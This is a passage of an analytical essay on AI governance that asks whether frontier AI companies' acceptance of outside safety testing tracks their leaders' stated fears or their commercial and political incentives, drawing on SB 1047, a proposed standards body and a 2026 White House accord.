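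Meta objected mainly because it didn't want to be liable for what other people did with its open-weight models. Wiener had already narrowed the bill so that developers only had to be able to shut down copies of a model under their control, but Meta still opposed it. Google also opposed the bill, and trade groups it helps fund argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the makers of general-purpose models alone.

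Anthropic's position was the most complicated. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted California to hold companies liable after a catastrophe but to have much less power to enforce safety rules before any harm occurred, because it thought the science was too young for officials to write good rules. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. The belief account doesn't obviously predict Anthropic's position, because Amodei was among the most worried leaders and liability after a catastrophe is a poor substitute for preventing one, though the threat of liability may make companies more careful.

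Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### Hassabis's standards body

The 2026 dispute began on 14 July, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit that regulates brokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

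At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The proposal went well beyond the voluntary reviews in Trump's June executive order, and beyond SB 1047, because outsiders would examine the model itself and could keep it off the market.

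The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers. Some would check whether a model tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards, so the body would look for loss of control as well as misuse. Hassabis also wanted it to check that people could read a model's reasoning. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

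Industry would supply most of the money for the watchdog Hassabis proposed. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said independent members would form a majority of its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other laboratories, and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Amodei had separately proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

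Altman, Nadella and Pichai publicly supported Hassabis's plan. Pichai's support is unsurprising because Google DeepMind is part of Google. In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing how to create such a body.

The comparison with FINRA has a weakness. 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, noted that FINRA oversees more than 3,000 financial firms but plays almost no part in approving new investment products. Hassabis's body would therefore have had a power over new products that FINRA hardly uses. It would also have had far fewer members, giving each more influence.

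### How the plan failed

White House officials briefed Trump and several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the idea in mid-August. Trump and Zuckerberg then spoke by phone in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official cited by 凤凰网 said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan on the call. A second person cited by the outlet said that Trump had phoned Zuckerberg, and that Zuckerberg hadn't asked him to change his position but had told him only that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's views on AI.

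News outlets chose between these versions. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) presented the second person's account as fact, while the headline over Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, described Zuckerberg as phoning Trump. What Zuckerberg asked for matters more than who made the call, but even the milder request could have weakened the body a great deal. Trump was known for preferring light regulation, and a tester run by people who share that preference is less likely to delay a launch.

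Constantin also described a second option then under discussion in the White House. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had proposed a voluntary scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. American studios can release a film without a rating, though many cinemas won't show it. An AI developer could presumably release a model without one too, and customers would decide whether that mattered to them. A rating might still influence large corporate buyers, but it couldn't stop a launch, and a company that expected a bad rating could choose not to apply.

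On 17 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang had each lobbied Trump against the standards body, and that the plan had then stalled. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, says they warned that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the summary, they also objected to how it would be set up and run, and leaned towards keeping the existing rules. The summary says they met Trump separately over several weeks, but *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) says they made separate phone calls the week before.

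Trump might have dropped the plan even without the lobbying. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted stronger oversight, but Sacks had been urging him to keep regulation to a minimum. Trump himself had said that slowing AI down could help China and that the government could manage the industry with its existing powers.

Congress didn't make testing compulsory. Opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have required access to models 45 days before launch, compared with 30 days in Hassabis's plan. The extra 15 days could matter a lot to a company that releases models often. If Musk kept to the monthly releases he had announced, a 45-day rule would mean that xAI finished each new model before it could release the previous one.

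### An accord that everyone could sign

Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped to stop one form of oversight, soon helped to shape another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner about a week after the *Journal*'s report. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft was not among them, although Nadella had supported Hassabis's plan. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

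1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from getting into other people's systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

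The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The external auditor in the accord closely resembles the one in SB 1047. In both, the company hires an outsider who checks its safety procedures but doesn't have to test unreleased models. SB 1047 also included a published report, access for the attorney general to the unpublished parts, and fines. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 but signed the accord. They seem to have been willing to accept an auditor as long as nobody outside the company could force them to act on the findings.

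That may be too harsh on OpenAI and Google, which were supporting a much stronger body at the time. For them, the accord was what remained after that plan failed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei wanted an agency that could block his own company's models, and Huang had complained for months about talk of doom. Both were willing to sign the accord, so a signature on it is not evidence of which view the signer holds.

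The accord sets no date for hiring the auditors. Stan reported that the six companies later agreed to hire them by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether any of them has.

### Who gains when everyone has to test

Companies may also ask for rules out of self-interest. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. An AI company that already pays for outside testing would lose little if the law required it, while a rival that doesn't test would have to start.

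Suppose a law requires a 30-day outside test before each launch, and each day of delay costs a company $20 million in sales. One developer already spends those 30 days on outside testing, so the law costs it only $5 million in paperwork. Its rival has never used outside testers and loses 30 days of sales, or $600 million. If a tenth of those sales go to the first developer, it gains $60 million, or $55 million after paperwork. It would gain from the law even if it captured only 1% of its rival's lost sales.

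The result depends heavily on how much testing the first company actually does. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before launch, a long time by industry standards. If the law made OpenAI wait another eight days, the delay would cost it $160 million on top of the paperwork, and it would need to capture more than a quarter of its rival's lost sales to gain more than it lost. A developer that gives testers only three days would have even less to gain.

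Hassabis's plan only partly fits this explanation. He would have exempted start-ups and academics whose models were behind the frontier, which a company trying to crush small competitors would not have offered. But the plan would have covered sufficiently capable foreign and open-weight models, and open-weight models compete with Google's on price. It would probably have been most burdensome for developers such as Meta and xAI, which were close enough to the frontier to need a pass but had less experience of outside testing.

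A leader who fears catastrophe would also want rivals tested, because a disaster caused by someone else's model would be just as deadly. Support for the standards body is therefore weak evidence of either motive. It helps to look at the same companies in both disputes.

| Company | Leader's stated concern | Outside safety testing | SB 1047 (2024) | Standards body (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerned | Extensive | Cautious support once amended | Took part in talks to create one |
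| Google | Hassabis concerned, Pichai mixed | Government and private testers | Opposed | Proposed by Hassabis, backed by Pichai |
| OpenAI | Mixed | Extensive | Opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Dismissive, then mixed | Private testers in 2026 | Opposed | Reportedly opposed |
| xAI | Concerned | Little reported | Supported by Musk | Reportedly opposed |

In 2026 the three companies with the strongest records of outside testing favoured the body, and the two with weaker records reportedly opposed it. That pattern doesn't hold for 2024, when OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 even though they already used outside testers. The leaders' stated fears fit the 2024 positions better, with Amodei and Musk on one side and Zuckerberg on the other. Altman shouldn't count as evidence for that fit, because his views were coded "mixed" partly on the basis of his later opposition to compulsory vetting. Google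 counts against it if Hassabis's views are the ones that matter, because he signed the statement on extinction a year before his company opposed the bill.

The 2026 pattern has another possible cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tested most, but they were also in the lead, and Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang expected them to dominate the body. Five companies are too few to separate these explanations.

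### What changed for each company

OpenAI's reversal is smaller than it looks, because in the summer of 2024 Kwon asked for federal rules and OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. Hassabis's plan was federal too. But a preference for federal rules can't explain why Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that vetting models before release would be disastrous. Hassabis proposed such vetting as the second stage of his plan.

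In 2024, a developer that defeated SB 1047 could expect to face no comparable rule. By July 2026, OpenAI's alternative to compulsory testing was the risk of a sudden freeze like the one on Anthropic's models, which had taken two and a half weeks of negotiation to lift. A body with known tests and a 30-day limit would have been clearly preferable. Altman may also have become more frightened of AI, but the change in OpenAI's circumstances is enough to explain the change in its position.

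The same reasoning applies to Google, except that Hassabis was worried about AI in both years. His plan reflects that worry by including tests for deception and a possible slowdown. A company that wanted only protection from sudden bans could have proposed testing only for hacking, the government's main concern. His beliefs probably shaped what Google proposed, while the freeze on Anthropic's models, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call", made the proposal timely.

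Anthropic was the only one of the five companies to lean towards compulsory rules both times. In 2024 Amodei favoured liability after a disaster, and in 2026 he wanted an agency that could stop a launch. His stated fear had grown in that time, as the belief account would predict, but so had Anthropic's lead and its investment in testing. Still, his position is harder to explain by commercial advantage alone, because an agency with the power to block models would probably have examined Anthropic's first, and the company had just experienced being blocked.

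Meta opposed both measures, first to protect open models and then while it was trying to catch up with closed ones. Zuckerberg's explanation in 2026 was that AI companies already had enough responsibility and incentive to build safe technology. He also publicly endorsed independent evaluators two days before the *Journal*'s report appeared. The two positions are compatible if he objected to a tester that his competitors might control and Meta couldn't replace. The accord he helped shape avoided that problem by having each company hire its own auditor.

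Duprey pointed out that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang also shared a financial interest, having committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. Delays are expensive for anyone with idle data centres. But OpenAI and Google had also made enormous commitments and still supported the body, so spending on this scale can't by itself explain who opposed it.

Musk's positions are the hardest to explain by belief, because he said much the same about the danger in 2024 and 2026. Rivalry with OpenAI fits both positions. He endorsed SB 1047 three weeks after filing a new lawsuit against OpenAI and days after OpenAI opposed the bill. In 2026, OpenAI was one of the three companies expected to dominate the new body. The bill would also have applied to xAI, which is evidence that he was sincere, but his endorsement was a single post about a bill that Newsom might veto anyway.

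Musk's defenders can point to differences between the two measures. Under SB 1047, an elected attorney general would have enforced the law, and each company would have chosen its own auditor. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading laboratories would have helped write the first tests and paid much of the cost. Someone who sincerely feared AI and distrusted Altman could reasonably have wanted SB 1047 but not Hassabis's plan. Such a person would still want somebody to test the most capable models, and would have had every reason to suggest a different tester while he had the president's attention, but Musk isn't known to have suggested one.

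## Which account predicts better

Either Musk's fear of AI or his rivalry with OpenAI can explain his positions on compulsory testing after the fact. A fairer test compares the predictions each account makes before anyone looks at the cases. The belief account and the incentive account make different predictions about which companies use outside testers, whether testing changes with politics, who does the testing and what the testers look for.

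### Which companies test

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the best snapshot. It covers one leading model from each of nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The leaders of Alibaba and DeepSeek have said too little about catastrophe to count as worried or unworried, which leaves seven companies.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta all used outside testers before launch. The index found no mention of outside testers in the model card for xAI's Grok 4.1 or in public information about Mistral's model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is the only one of the seven that clearly said it had commissioned no outside tests, in its answer to a survey.

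The belief account does not fit Z.ai well. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. No other company leader in the index signed. Someone who wants such a ban should also want outsiders to check his own company's models. The incentive account fits better, because China has no binding national rules on the most extreme AI risks and Z.ai loses little by forgoing outside testing.

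xAI is a second miss for the belief account, since Musk has warned about AI for years. Mistral is a hit. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *Le Monde* that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", so his dismissive views are not just a relic of 2024.

The companies with worried leaders did not use more testers either. The index lists only UK AISI as an outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI used at least five organisations for GPT-5.5, and Meta used eight for Muse Spark, including four for work on biological risks. METR tested Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 soon afterwards, so comparing single releases may exaggerate the gap. But the index's expert reviewers saw a similar mismatch in the conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy" for what companies do.

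### Whether testing changes with politics

If leaders' beliefs decide whether companies accept outside testing, that testing should stay steady when the political mood changes. OpenAI's did in one respect, the length of time evaluators had access to its models. In 2025, when Washington favoured deregulation, one evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5 for between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In late 2026, after officials had considered compulsory approval and frozen Anthropic's models, SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days.

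This steadiness counts against the idea that OpenAI tests only when threatened with a law. But Altman's public position on regulation changed twice in those years, so his stated beliefs don't explain the steadiness well either. OpenAI may have kept doing what it was used to.

Other changes closely tracked political shifts. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI as the administration turned towards safety, and Anthropic left UK AISI out of its September release while the White House was objecting to British testing.

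The time outside testers get may also have shrunk as competition grew. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Those experts may have received the model later, and companies often don't disclose how long testers had. Still, Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra suggest a much faster process.

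### Who tests, and what for

The incentive account predicts that companies will favour government testers, because governments can help or hurt them most. The index lists three private testers for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro (Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and no government testers. All eight of Meta's testers were also private, and Meta was resisting CAISI at the time. But the incentive account also predicts that a company will side with the more powerful government when two disagree, as Anthropic seems to have done.

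The incentive account also predicts that companies will arrange tests for misuse first, because American officials care most about it. The May agreements with CAISI focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). But outside testers looked for loss of control at all four companies in the index that used them. A supporter of the incentive account could answer that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice cover loss of control, but that would be a different prediction, made after seeing the result.

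This failure does little to support the belief account. Outsiders tested for loss of control both at companies whose leaders were concerned, like Hassabis, and at those whose leaders had mixed views, like Altman. A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used Apollo, which specialises in testing for scheming. The risks a company tests for may depend partly on which evaluators it can find.

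### The score

In the table, a "hit" means the result matches the account's prediction, and "unclear" means the evidence is missing or fits either outcome.

| Result | Belief account | Incentive account |
|---|---|---|
| **Across companies** | | |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with concerned leaders, use outside testers | Hit | Hit |
| OpenAI, with a mixed leader, uses more testers than Anthropic | Miss | Hit |
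| xAI, with a concerned leader, reports little outside testing | Miss | Unclear |
| Z.ai, with a concerned leader, commissioned none | Miss | Hit |
| Mistral, with a dismissive leader, has no known outside tests | Hit | Unclear |
| **As politics changed** | | |
| OpenAI and Anthropic kept their testers in 2025 | Hit | Miss |
| Three companies signed with CAISI in May 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| Anthropic left out UK AISI while the White House objected | Miss | Hit |
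| Meta used Apollo after Wang arrived and SB 53 took effect | Hit | Hit |
| **Kind of tester** | | |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind use private evaluators | Hit | Miss |
| Meta chose private evaluators and put off CAISI | Unclear | Miss |
| **Subject tested** | | |
| Four companies let outsiders test for loss of control | Unclear | Miss |

The belief account has five hits and five misses, and the incentive account has six hits and four misses. That difference is too small to favor either account, especially since some rows overlap and another judge would score a few differently. For example, xAI's row is unclear for the incentive account. SpaceX needs Washington's goodwill, but outsiders don't know whether CAISI has tested a Grok model.

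The subjects of the wrong predictions are more informative. Three of the incentive account's four wrong predictions concern who did the testing or what the testers looked for, while all of the belief account's concern which companies test and how they respond to governments.

### How little seven companies can prove

Suppose five of seven companies have leaders who are concerned about risk, and two have dismissive ones. Four of the five accept outside testing, and neither of the other two does. Luck could easily produce this pattern, even though it looks like good evidence for the belief account.

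There are 35 ways to choose which four of the seven companies test. In five of those, all four testers have concerned leaders, because any one of the five companies with concerned leaders could be the one that doesn't test. If leaders' views made no difference and every choice were equally likely, the probability that all four testers would have concerned leaders is 5/35, or about 14%.

A perfect split, where all five companies with concerned leaders accept outside testing and the other two don't, is stronger evidence for the belief account. There are 21 ways to choose five companies from seven, and only one gives this split, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. Many researchers call a result statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%, so even a perfect split would only just qualify.

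The real seven agree much less. In a two-group split, Altman counts as concerned because he signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Zuckerberg counts as dismissive.

| Seven companies | Concerned leader: tested | Dismissive leader: tested | Probability of a split at least as favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 5/35, or 14% |
| Invented example, with one company recoded to make a perfect split | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1/21, or 5% |
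| Real companies, June 2026 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 25/35, or 71% |
| Real companies, with xAI recoded as testing | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 11/21, or 52% |
| Real companies, with Meta recoded as having a concerned leader | 4 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 15/35, or 43% |

Both ways of recoding the real companies are reasonable. The index covered Grok 4.1, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from two months before the index's cut-off date, reports that outside evaluators had an early version of the newer model. Meta changes groups if Wang's views matter more than Zuckerberg's. Recoding one company moves the probability by 19 or 28 percentage points, so a researcher could shift the result considerably towards a preferred answer.

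Sorting the same companies by nationality gives a neater result. Four of the five American companies accepted outside testing, while Mistral and Z.ai did not. As in the invented example, a split like this would occur by chance 14% of the time. A supporter of the incentive account could say that American companies accept testing because the US government can hurt them. But those five companies also keep the weights of their leading models private, while Mistral and Z.ai publish theirs. We can't tell from these seven companies whether political pressure or closed weights explains the difference.

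The calculation also treats the companies as independent, but they share evaluators, hire one another's staff and follow the same news from Washington. A few cases can still disprove a strict rule, and Z.ai shows that having a worried chief executive isn't enough to make a company test.

### Looking inside a decision

Counting companies doesn't show why each one decided as it did, which is the best kind of evidence. Political scientists look for this evidence through process tracing, in which they examine one decision at a time and search for facts they would expect to find if one explanation were true but not if its rivals were.

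The reasons companies give publicly are usually the weakest evidence of their motives. OpenAI writes that independent organisations "bring additional perspectives" and that publishing their findings builds trust. A company worried about risk would write that, but so would one that only wanted to look responsible.

If California's SB 53 led Meta to use Apollo, someone at Meta must have been thinking about the law before the company booked the test. An Apollo contract signed before anyone expected the law would rule that explanation out, but a later one wouldn't prove it, because Wang's team had also arrived by then. Researchers call this a hoop test, one that can rule out an explanation but can't prove it.

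A "smoking gun" is evidence that would strongly support one account if found. For the incentive account, it could be a lobbyist's memo recommending an outside test as a way to stop a bill. For the belief account, it could be a message in which Zuckerberg asked for Apollo to test the model because he feared it was scheming. Failing to find either would show little, because companies keep such documents private.

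One document could provide more evidence than all seven companies, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the two accounts start out equally likely, and outsiders would find the lobbyist's memo in 20% of cases if the incentive account is right and in 1% if the belief account is right. Finding the memo would raise the probability of the incentive account from 50% to 95%, while searching and not finding it would lower that probability only to 45%.

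The best evidence would be a record that settles which account is right, such as minutes of a meeting where lobbyists told the chief executive that a test had no political value, the sales team asked to launch at once, and the chief executive ordered the test anyway out of fear of what the model might do.

No public evidence shows directly why a company accepted or refused outside testing. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show why people founded OpenAI, but not why it let testers in. The White House said it wanted to review American models before Britain did. That statement is more relevant because it concerns particular tests and came with a reason, but it doesn't show that this is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Contracts with evaluators, internal messages about who should get access, and testimony from former staff would help.

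### Explanations that need neither account

Some companies may not have the staff to arrange outside tests. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But Z.ai commissioned no tests, even though the institute's reviewers gave both it and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Leaders and incentives also affect how many safety staff a company hires, so they may explain the staff shortage itself.

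A company well behind the frontier might see little point in testing, because more capable models are already on sale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria. On the governance criteria, Anthropic got 49% and OpenAI 35%, compared with 25% for Microsoft and 21% for Amazon. One possible explanation in the paper is that developers of less capable models face less outside pressure to show that they manage risk. Distance from the frontier would then be partly a matter of incentives. However, companies outside the leading five got the highest score on 16 of the criteria, and the scores are for written policies, not tests. Distance also can't explain why xAI reported no outside safety tests for Grok 4.5 in the areas where it had caught up with its rivals.

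Among the seven companies, those that keep their model weights closed generally accept more outside testing, as the split by nationality showed. Meta also began using private evaluators for catastrophic risks with its first major closed model. The exceptions are xAI, which keeps its leading models closed and reports little testing, and OpenAI, which sought outside review before it published the weights of gpt-oss. If openness is the main cause, we should expect Meta to stop using outside testers when it next releases a leading model openly.

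There may also be too few good evaluators. In the index, Apollo worked for three of the four companies that tested, and Irregular and SecureBio each worked for both OpenAI and Meta. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a company that searches early and finds nobody qualified. But Meta came late to this kind of testing and still found eight organisations for a single launch. A shortage better explains why tests are short than why some companies have none. If a shortage were keeping smaller developers from testing, evaluators should be able to describe requests they had turned down.

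Finally, companies may copy one another, which sociologists call mimetic isomorphism. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that newcomers copy an established organisation to adopt methods people already accept and to avoid its mistakes. Written safety policies seem to have spread this way. The first appeared in 2023, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of existing policies dated from 2025. However, sixteen companies had promised such policies in Seoul in 2024, so many may have been keeping a promise rather than copying. Imitation also explains policies better than it explains testing, since xAI copied the policy without reporting much testing.

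No published study seems to have directly compared these explanations for outside testing, possibly because the data are poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that safety practices are hard to compare between companies when nobody assesses them in a shared way.

The closest attempt is Wang, Huang and colleagues' audit of the promises AI companies made to the White House. It scored sixteen companies on their disclosures up to the end of 2024, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. If membership made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 8,008, so it is far stronger statistically than any of the evidence from the seven companies.

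The result is also very hard to interpret. The six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, and they include some of the richest developers. Money, public attention, closeness to the frontier and imitation could all explain why they ranked highest. Leaders' fear is a less likely cause, because Meta was one of the six while Zuckerberg and LeCun were still dismissing the danger.

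### A combined view

The pattern of hits and misses suggests that each account is right about a different part of the decision. Incentives would set the minimum amount of outside testing, and leaders' beliefs would affect how much deeper and earlier a company goes. In the simplest version,

outside testing = the larger of (what incentives demand) and (what the leader would choose anyway).

Suppose political pressure forces AI companies to give outside testers at least five days of access. A company whose leader would choose 20 days gives 20, and one whose leader would choose none gives five. If the minimum rises to ten days, only the second company changes. If it rises to 30, both give 30 regardless of what their leaders believe.

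The White House accord of September 2026 looks like such a minimum. Stan reports that all six signatories agreed to hire auditors, to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. Amodei and Huang disagree on almost everything about AI risk, but their companies accepted the same deadlines.

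When Anthropic left out UK AISI, it did less outside testing than before, which the simple version of this account doesn't explain. The most likely incentive was pressure to do less. The account therefore has to allow incentives to set a maximum amount of testing as well as a minimum. That makes it harder to disprove, so a maximum should count as an explanation only when there is separate evidence that someone powerful objected to the test.

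The half of the account about leaders' beliefs has a more serious problem. If it is right, companies whose leaders are concerned about risk should give testers deeper and earlier access. The index has some evidence on this for the four companies that tested.

| Company | Leader | Deepest access reported | Longest access | Outside tests finished before wide internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerned | Pre-release model with its full chain of thought | Not specified | Not specified |
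| Google DeepMind | Concerned | Model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Mixed | Helpful-only model | Two to three weeks | No |
| Meta | Mixed | Helpful-only model | Not specified | Yes |

Altman's OpenAI and Zuckerberg's Meta gave some testers a helpful-only model. Hassabis's Google DeepMind gave shallower access, only turning off the filters around its model. Only Meta reported that outside testers finished before its own staff used the model widely. On this evidence, leaders' fears don't predict depth of access, though Wang's concern might explain Meta's result and the evidence has too many gaps for a firm conclusion.

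The combined view is therefore a better description of the past than either account alone, but it hasn't yet passed a test of its own. Any of these results would count heavily against it:

- Companies that already test more than the rules demand cut back to the new minimum when the rules tighten. An early chance to see this will come in January 2028, when Illinois's SB 315 is due to start requiring yearly outside audits of large developers. Cutting back would suggest that the extra testing never came from belief.
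- Companies with concerned leaders give testers no more time or access than their rivals over the next few major releases, once companies disclose enough to fill the gaps in the table.
- Someone with very different views takes charge of a company's releases, the rules and contracts stay the same, and the depth of outside testing doesn't change.
- A company whose leader plays down the danger keeps up thorough outside testing after the pressure to do so has gone. This would show that incentives weren't holding its testing up. Meta could provide such a case if Washington lost interest in AI safety again and Wang left.
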